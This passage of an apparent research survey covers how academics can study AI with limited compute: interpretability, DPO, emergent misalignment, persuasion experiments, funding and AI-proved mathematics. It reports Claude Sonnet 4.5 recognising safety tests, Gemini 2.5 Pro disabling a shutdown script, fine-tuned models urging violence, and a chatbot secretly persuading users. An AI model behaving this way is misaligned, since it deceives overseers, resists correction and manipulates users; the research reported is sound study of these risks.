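The main objection to all this work is that small or old models may differ from frontier ones in the ways that matter. Researchers have since tested this directly for the modular addition study by looking for its circles in ordinary language models.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the models represent a number as a kind of helix, made up of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a straight line for the number's rough size. When a model adds 34 and 29, the circle with a period of 10 combines the last digits, 4 and 9, to give 3, the last digit of 63.

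The researchers fitted this helix, which uses only nine numbers, to the activations. They then gave GPT-J a different sum and inserted the fitted values for the original number. This pushed the model towards the original answer 86% as strongly as inserting all the real activations did. The method Nanda and colleagues found in a toy model therefore seems to occur in models that nobody designed to add. However, the detailed evidence comes mostly from GPT-J, and a rival study attributes the models' arithmetic to rules of thumb in particular neurons. The helix also did worse than a standard statistical summary on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5.

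Results on a bigger model were less encouraging. In 2023 Tom Lieberum, who had worked on the modular addition study, and colleagues at DeepMind analysed how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Standard methods found the parts of the model that chose the letter of the answer. But when the team replaced the letters with other labels, their explanation of what those parts represented only partly held.

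Some behaviour barely exists in small models. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. According to Google DeepMind's post, Anthropic's researchers found a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and when they subtracted it from the activations, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The direction might itself have contained some misbehaviour, though DeepMind's team doubts it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this simple method.

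That case supports both sides, because outsiders could not have discovered the problem in a small model, but the solution used a technique that a student can learn on one. Methods may therefore carry over more reliably than particular findings. DeepMind's team thinks that most insights from today's models won't apply directly to future ones, and that these insights are mainly useful for showing which methods work. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave much more widely, has nonetheless appeared in both small and large models.

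### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026) measured the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each open-weight model on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
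|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 93 days behind, a lag that grows each day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using its own index, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

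These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, where developers can't train on the questions. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

The age of the models researchers study is a bigger problem for interpretability. Kantamneni and Tegmark's main model was nearly four years old when their paper came out. The open-weight models in language papers are mostly small, while Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, its weights would fill 14 80 GB A100s. A better shared service would reduce this delay more than another open-weight release that few academics can run.

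### Pragmatism and curiosity

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, much as Nanda and colleagues had done with their toy network. By late 2025 it thought that goal was far out of reach and urged other researchers, in universities as well as companies, to choose problems differently. It recommended starting from something that would help artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) turn out well, then finding a "proxy task", a concrete test on today's models that would show whether researchers are making progress.

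In one such test, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. By contrast, the team had spent much of 2024 making SAEs copy activations more accurately with fewer features. It later found that nobody knew how accurate a copy had to be for the SAE to be useful.

The team also wants researchers to follow their comparative advantage. For people trained in interpretability, it lists working with activations, investigating odd behaviour in depth and finding things nobody was looking for. Google DeepMind applies this to particular problems in a companion post. Probes are promising as monitors because they reuse calculations the model has already done, so they need almost no extra computing power. Models that reason at length before answering are understudied, since most methods examine the calculation of one token at a time.

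Two pieces of advice suit small labs. One is to try simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and the model always complied. Anyone with access to the API and the model's reasoning could have done this. The other is to limit open-ended exploration, ideally to two weeks, and then look for a way to test what was found.

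The team is wary of toy models and of small, old ones such as GPT-2, because their quirks may not occur elsewhere. It still allows projects on them but asks for a stronger justification. This advice is harder for a university to follow. The post attributes some of an Anthropic team's success to being among the first to examine each new frontier model, when much is left to find. An academic who pursues the same discoveries starts months later.

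Several academics have defended a freer approach. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a reply given as a talk at a conference workshop that December, uses Galileo as its example. Venetian senators valued the telescope for spotting distant ships, but Galileo also pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking is, because researchers can take a model apart and inspect every calculation. After a reader pointed out that Galileo already cared about whether the Earth went round the Sun, Bau agreed and revised the text. The correction makes the example more useful, because Galileo had a question that the telescope could help answer.

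Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a few months before DeepMind's post. Potts argues that AI needs deep theories and that many subjects now central to AI once looked like dead ends, but admits having no convincing example of interpretability making AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its answers, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the training and instructions. Potts wants researchers to do more theory, study more of the behaviour people care about, and rely less on safety to justify the field.

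Other academics are closer to DeepMind's position. In the Oxford research agenda *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) complains that explanations of models rarely lead to action. The agenda proposes tools that would let a doctor or lawyer question a model's behaviour and request a correction without knowing how the model works inside.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members differ on how many. It argues only that too many already do, and admits that this is hard to measure. Its request for a concrete test seems right even for curiosity-driven work, and the modular addition study would have passed, because its authors predicted what removing each part of the network would do. The two-week limit is more doubtful for universities. A company team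 can drop a project and start on the next frontier model, while a doctoral student has several years and can take on a slower question that nobody at a company has time for.

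## Alignment research without frontier computing power

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Unlike proteins or languages, these systems are products that a few companies build and control. Some problems, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's skill at recognising safety tests, appear only in the newest models. A biologist can use a good new method immediately, but a method for training safer chatbots protects few people until a company adopts it.

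Even so, some of the most influential recent results needed only a few GPUs, or none.

### Direct preference optimization

A newly pretrained language model continues text but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. In the early 2020s companies mostly fixed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe its usual stages:

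1. Fine-tune the model on examples of good answers.
2. Have it write two answers to each prompt, and ask people which they prefer. Train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the preferred answers.
3. Let the language model write new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from the original.

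The last stage takes a lot of computing power and is often unstable, because the program has to run several models and keep generating text. The Stanford team showed that ordinary fine-tuning on the human comparisons could replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

The reward model relies on a standard assumption about choices. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

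P(people prefer A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model π that maximises

average of [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Here y is an answer written by π, π(y) is the probability that π gives it, π_ref is the original model, and β sets the price of drifting. The team's derivation goes as follows:

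1. For any reward, the best model is π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. It makes an answer more likely the higher its reward. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. This formula is useless by itself, since finding Z means adding up every possible answer. But it can be turned round to give the reward: r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
3. The formula for people's choices uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels.

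That leaves a loss containing nothing but the two language models:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l) / π_ref(l)))

The answer people preferred is w, and the one they rejected is l. Suppose β is 0.5.

| Change since training began | Predicted chance that people prefer w | Loss | Strength of the next push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| w twice as likely, l half as likely | 67% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
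| w half as likely, l twice as likely | 33% | 1.10 | 0.67 |

Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes for pairs the model ranks incorrectly. When the team removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimization controlled the sentiment of a text better than reinforcement learning did, and did as well or better at summarising and at answering single questions. Meta used it to train Llama 3 in 2024, and Ai2 used it for its OLMo chat models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reviews the literature on the method, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) covers it.

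The basic method learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the model gets no feedback on the new answers it writes during training. In 2024 Hamish Ivison and colleagues at Ai2 and the University of Washington found that reinforcement learning did slightly better on the same data, but that improving the data helped more. Companies still use reinforcement learning for maths and code, where a program can check the answers.

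The method is a useful but limited contribution to safety. It needs less computing power than RLHF but has the same goal, which is to match people's judgements, including their mistakes. A model trained this way therefore learns to flatter if raters prefer flattery.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, mostly from small non-profits and universities, reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task could change its behavior in general. They paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws but didn't mention them, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these through OpenAI's paid service. When the team asked the model about things unrelated to programming, it sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity.

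Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, as Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. So the flawed code alone doesn't explain the result, and the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter.

How often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions the original team had selected for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

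OpenAI took up the finding within months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Rewarding bad answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

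To find out why, the OpenAI team trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and looked for features that became stronger after the bad fine-tuning. They tested the 1,000 most promising of 2.1 million features by steering the model with each. Adding one of these, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on only 200 good examples also removed the misalignment entirely.

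Outsiders could discover emergent misalignment by paying for API access, but only OpenAI could examine GPT-4o's activations or repeat the experiment on a version without safety training. Academics then applied OpenAI's explanation to models they could inspect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues in Bonn (2026) found similar persona features in four open-weight models. They also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text related to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

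### Does it happen in small models?

In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters by training it on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Almost any lab could then afford to study the subject. One follow-up, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), used 1,247 harmful medical examples.

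Insecure code is much less reliable. Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open models twice from different random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect both times. Three more showed it once.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. The ETH Zürich team fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

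change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived users 50% of the time before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards, the change is scored as 0.5. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not test for a threshold at 200 billion. But Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger link with size when they used medical data, so the range of models and the choice of data don't fully explain the disagreement. The two teams also used different questions and training settings.

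The ETH team's separate scores revealed changes that the usual questions missed. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average score of zero across the eight models on the original eight questions, but it increased discrimination by 0.18 on the new measure. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. However, the team trained each of the 104 combinations only once because repeating them would have taken far more GPU time. Repetition matters because three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models showed the effect with one seed but not the other. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that seemingly minor properties of the training data can strongly affect the result.

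Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. A developer who unknowingly trains on bad data might therefore avoid misalignment by stopping early, though the model would still learn to write insecure code.

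Daniel Tan and colleagues proposed another remedy, inoculation prompting. It adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model is less likely to behave that way when nobody asks. In one test this cut emergent misalignment from about 20% to 3%, though some prompts could bring it back. Anthropic said in late 2025 that it was using inoculation prompting to train Claude. In less than a year, work that began with an outside experiment had affected how a company trains its products.

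### Experiments on persuasion

Some safety questions need volunteers much more than GPUs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change people's minds better than skilled humans. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

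| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics and had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising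 money for Save the Children.

Most of the effort went into recruiting and organising people. The four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Paying the debaters for eight hours of preparation at £30 an hour cost about £13,000, and their bonuses for individual conversations added roughly £9,000. An ordinary university group might struggle to pay for this. Several authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, as well as at Oxford.

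These participants had agreed to a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to influence people during ordinary use. They are two professors and a doctoral student at Columbia and Yale, and they built their own chatbot service and had 3,160 people use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

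Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, the researchers estimate shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, though the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

The chatbot had few opportunities to mention basic income. After five weeks only a third of the people in the secret persuasion group had seen it do so, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, which raised the share to 60%. If the secret arguments affected only the people who saw them, the effect on those people was about 0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Low exposure therefore explains only part of the difference, and passing remarks also seem to persuade much less than a full discussion.

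The experiment covered one issue, and the chatbot was meant to raise it at most once per relevant session, so a company that was less subtle might have more effect. Still, the experiment is a valuable correction to the earlier studies, and a company would have found it awkward to run on its own customers. Outsiders can also compare competing products. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

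### What outsiders can't study

University researchers cannot test how pretraining choices affect the largest models, and they can fine-tune closed models only where and how their developers allow. They also cannot observe how AI agents behave inside the companies that build them, where staff may use models before their public release.

Joining a company doesn't guarantee access to the best models. Some company employees report having little more access than academics, though David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers think they have to work in industry to study these models.

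### Grants and company programmes

The largest recent scheme for outside researchers is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with other governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages about £450,000 per project. At the launch, the UK government also announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon.

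According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. Shortlisted applicants spend about four weeks improving their proposals with an assigned research sponsor. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, so a group needs an institution that can cover its costs in the meantime. Milestones suit a planned series of experiments better than an open-ended search.

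The government had promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. A professor who had hired a student expecting that money would have needed other funding. The institute's *Grants* page describes a smaller Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and considers requests for computing power case by case.

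Companies offer researchers access directly too:

- Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme with up to $50,000 in credits per project. The credits pay for using Claude in scientific research and are not specifically for alignment.
- Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month in computing, as Almeida (2026) reports in *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*. Fellows work with company mentors and are expected to produce publishable research.

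The fellowship is generous by academic standards. $60,000 would buy around 32,000 GPU-hours at the price Amazon charged for reserving A100s for five years, about $1.90 per GPU-hour. That is nearly three times what the median academic project has, in about the same number of months. But Anthropic directs the programme at its own high-priority questions, and over 40% of the first group then joined the company full-time. The programme may be a great opportunity for students, but it can also draw them away from university departments.

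In 2026, the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered grants, computing power and office space, and gave priority to people who would work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

### Collaboration and independence

Working with a company can give a researcher better models and a direct route to adoption. It can also restrict what the researcher publishes. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. This is one anonymous account, but a company clearly has more reason to publish a problem it has solved than one it hasn't.

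Outside grants reduce this pressure but don't remove it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help pay for the Alignment Project, and each funder may score applications by its own criteria. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, argued for funding "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". That is a good reason for companies to contribute, though a fund would be more independent if contributors did not help choose the projects.

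Philanthropic funding is similarly concentrated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It funded the study of secret persuasion and is the main funder of Transformer. This doesn't show that it influenced their conclusions, but a field with few funders may neglect questions those funders consider unimportant.

A university is probably safest using company models and credits while keeping the right to choose its questions and publish the results. Researchers can also include an open-weight model in each study, so that part of the work survives if the company withdraws access.

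### How much academia contributes

People in the field disagree about whether universities matter much for AI safety. Sceptics think that the central problems need people who concentrate on them, and that academics working on related subjects rarely help. They also consider universities too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

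Academics also put papers online before review, so the complaint about speed is weaker than it looks. A lack of focus is the more serious objection. Suppose 2,000 academics work on subjects related to alignment. If 5% of their effort helps, that equals 100 full-time researchers, but if only 0.5% helps, it equals 10. Much of the disagreement is about this percentage, which nobody has measured.

Academics also have complaints about the specialists. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe described in 2024 how money and student demand had drawn language researchers into the new interpretability field. Others in language research complained that newcomers ignored academic conferences and rediscovered existing methods. Critics of research on "scheming" (an AI secretly pursuing its own goals) warn that a small group of authors who expect dangerous AI may read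 too much into their results. Outside review is most useful when researchers share expectations.

Counting contributions by institution also doesn't show how the work happens. The Stanford group improved alignment training while trying to make fine-tuning simpler. Specialists outside the large companies and their university co-authors discovered emergent misalignment, and OpenAI explained much of it. Political scientists ran the field experiment on persuasion. These examples make it hard to argue that academia can be ignored, though the sceptics may be right that most academic work on related subjects doesn't help.

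The number of people already working on a question is a better guide for a new group. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that companies have the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff adjusting models' behaviour after pretraining. It estimates that 10 to 50 people, many of them academics, work on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. These figures are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each topic, but one more student would clearly make a bigger difference to unlearning.

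### Choosing a project with 11,808 GPU-hours

With the median project's budget of 11,808 GPU-hours, a lab that wants to work on emergent misalignment could run a fine-tuning study, build a benchmark or pretrain small models.

For the fine-tuning study, suppose the lab trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. Training takes about 20 minutes on an A100, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Testing the model takes much longer. The ETH team's benchmark has 3,202 questions, so generating ten answers to each would give about 32,000. If a judge model with 70 billion parameters processes 800 tokens for each answer, including the question and instructions, judging takes about 8 GPU-hours. Generating the answers and rerunning failures might bring the total to 15 GPU-hours.

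The lab could then use four models, five harmful datasets, a harmless version of each for comparison, and five random seeds. That makes 200 runs, which would take 3,000 GPU-hours.

Testing 20 open models on a benchmark might take 500 GPU-hours, at 25 hours each. The larger costs would be API fees for closed models and the time people spend writing questions and checking the judge. For the pretraining study, the lab could train models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, at 270 GPU-hours each. It might compare four versions of the training text, such as versions with more or fewer stories about villains, with five seeds each. Those 20 models would take 5,400 GPU-hours.

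| | Fine-tuning study | New benchmark | Small pretraining study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 3,000 | 500, plus API fees and staff time | 5,400 |
| Chance of being overtaken | High, since others can run it in days | High, unless it uses data or expertise that others lack | Lower, but larger studies have begun |
| Transfer to larger models | Uncertain, but partly testable | Good, since it can run on new models directly | Weakest |
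| Route to use | A company repeats the test or adopts a fix | Companies report their scores | A company changes its pretraining data |

The pretraining study addresses the most original question but is also the riskiest. A model trained on 20 billion tokens may be too weak to show emergent misalignment, so the lab should test one model before training the other 19. Even a positive result would be far from enough to persuade a company to change an expensive pretraining run. Cameron Tice and colleagues had also published a related experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters by early 2026.

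A benchmark transfers best because the lab can use it to test each new model. But the ETH team has just published a good one with public code, so another would need a clear advantage. Safety benchmarks can also mislead in a way that tests of ability mostly don't, because a model that recognises the test may behave well only while taking it.

The fine-tuning study is probably the best choice if it tests a remedy instead of finding another dataset that causes the problem. For example, the lab could check whether stopping early works across several kinds of harmful data, with enough seeds to rule out luck. It could use the ETH team's benchmark instead of building its own. Each run on a 70-billion-parameter model would take roughly 30 GPU-hours, so 50 runs would add about 1,500 hours. Cloud credits could pay for a few runs on a model above 200 billion parameters, where Schreiber and Goldstein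 found the strongest effects.

This plan would use less than half the lab's GPU-hours, which leaves room for mistakes. The lab would still have to work quickly, especially now that AI systems can run many such experiments themselves. A group with a good partner in political science or medicine might do better to study how people use AI, which would leave most of its GPU-hours unused.

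## Theory and automated research in 2026

Researchers without GPUs could always turn to theory, because proving something about algorithms took training, time and a library, and a data centre was little help. As late as September 2025, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought AI could help an expert get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025).

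A year later OpenAI set 10,000 AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks in many steps) to work on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The agents proved that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite at some point. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI released results on 372 problems on 6 October and more on 24 November.

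### What OpenAI proved

Several of the results concern calculations that computers do constantly:

- The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. Since the 1960s the best method for n measurements had taken about n log n steps. OpenAI found a very slightly faster one in October. In November it proved that the best possible figure, in the standard model of such calculations, is about n times the square root of log n. For a billion measurements, that replaces a factor of about 30 with one of about 5.5, ignoring constants.
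- Multiplying two n-digit numbers also takes slightly fewer than n log n steps. David Harvey, who had helped to find the n log n method, noted in October that this was widely believed to be the limit.
- A matrix is a table of numbers. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, so doubling n means eight times the work. OpenAI proved that the best method takes about n^(9/4), or 4.8 times the work. As Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains, the old conjecture was that multiplying matrices takes hardly longer than writing them down, which would make it four times.
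- Linear programming finds the best plan within given limits, such as the most profitable mix of products for a factory short of materials. OpenAI found an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) does not expect the October results to have direct practical uses soon, but thinks mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do a great deal with them.

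The proofs were cheap. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so if failures cost as much as successes, including them raises the cost per result to about $1,100 to $11,000. A doctoral student costs far more and may not solve the problem.

### Reading the proofs

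Of the October results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but hardly anyone understood the results yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture before OpenAI proved it. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximate answers than a standard method gives is infeasible. Aaronson, who is married to Moshkovitz, quotes her as saying that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She used OpenAI's Astra model to piece together the main claims, which were scattered through the text. She also suspects that a more natural proof exists, which would be worth finding even though the answer is known.

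Two outside mathematicians have already found a new result in the matrix paper by reading it carefully. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that nobody at OpenAI had noticed it. The result is a bound on how hard it is to decide whether all the items in a list are different. It grows faster than the length of the list, while earlier bounds of this kind grew only in proportion to it, and this settles a question from the 1970s.

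People have improved on AI results too. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture put the exponent of n at essentially 1, and the model's result exceeded that by about 10⁻³⁸. Aaronson (2026) notes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the margin to 0.014.

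The effect on existing research can be surprisingly benign. OpenAI's November papers disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about many-dimensional shapes with flat sides. The distance between two corners is the fewest edges connecting them, so opposite corners of a cube are three apart. The conjecture held that this distance never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of sides and dimensions. It matters because the simplex method, which planners have used for linear programming for nearly 80 years, moves from corner to corner along the edges. Since some shapes have corners too far apart, a method that only moves along edges cannot always be fast.

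Sophie Huiberts, who studies the simplex method at France's national research centre, calls the results "the end of an era" in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Huiberts believed the disproof without reading it because it came with a Lean certificate. The disproof has little practical relevance, partly because the smallest shape OpenAI constructed has a number of dimensions written as a 1 followed by 10¹⁹ zeros. But Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that the method is always fast if it first makes small changes to the limits, as real software does. The disproof shows that those changes are necessary in theory as well as useful in practice, which makes their theorem more important.

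Black and Xue (2026) had less luck with their timing. In July, four months before the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was disproved, they studied a version of it limited to a special class of paths in *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Gil Kalai (2026) reports that OpenAI solved both problems for which he had organised large online collaborations, in 2010 and 2015. He was especially happy about the progress on Hirsch. Jesús De Loera, another specialist, is planning an online seminar to study the new work.

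### What mathematicians will do instead

Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October to discuss how AI affects mathematical research. Their report, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), recommends that departments stop giving most of the credit to whoever proves something first. It would also reward people for turning correct AI proofs into readable mathematics, posing new questions, maintaining libraries of formal proofs, and making partial progress that AI later overtakes. The report also suggests that departments might accept job applications without research plans. This is sensible but alarming, because it means that experts can't expect young mathematicians to know what research will still be worth doing.

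In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT give a similar list and add a "big cleanup", in which mathematicians use AI to repair and formalise the existing literature. They would judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examinations than by papers. They also expect mathematicians to find work in AI safety.

The obvious objection is that AI can also help explain and formalise proofs. Moshkovitz needed it just to read one. Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may become better than people at choosing questions. They answer that mathematics exists to increase human understanding, and a machine can't understand it for people. That is a good reason to keep doing mathematics, but it doesn't settle who will pay for it, and hiring committees have not yet changed their habits.

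Opinions differ on how strongly to resist the AI companies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body formed in September, asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI continued these tests. Another group condemned the October release, saying that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson finds that position untenable, since anyone is free to try an open problem and anyone with a subscription will soon have similar tools. Tang and Zhao (2026) reported in the Harvard Crimson article *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching* that a dozen of the university's mathematicians were split over how far AI should go.

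Some people will leave mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch report that young people are already having second thoughts about it. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) remembers fellow students who gave up because the best students learned so much faster, and thinks every mathematician will soon know how that felt.

### Experiments run by agents

Experimental computer science is changing in much the same way. Julian Togelius, one of the two game AI professors who published 13 options for academics in 2023, is now recruiting for a new lab. In *Advice for young researchers*, Togelius (2026) finds that an agent given a research idea can return a finished paper. Like a doctoral student's first paper in the past, the result is usually solid, dull and badly written, with good statistics on a minor problem. Togelius concludes that students should aim for understanding, because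 they will need more of it to guide agents that do more of the work.

Students are not sure what to aim for. In *When We Did Research By Hand* (2026), Emmy Liu looks back on a doctorate that began at Carnegie Mellon University in 2021. Liu took up agents rather late and now hedges when younger students ask what to work on or whether to commit five years to a PhD.

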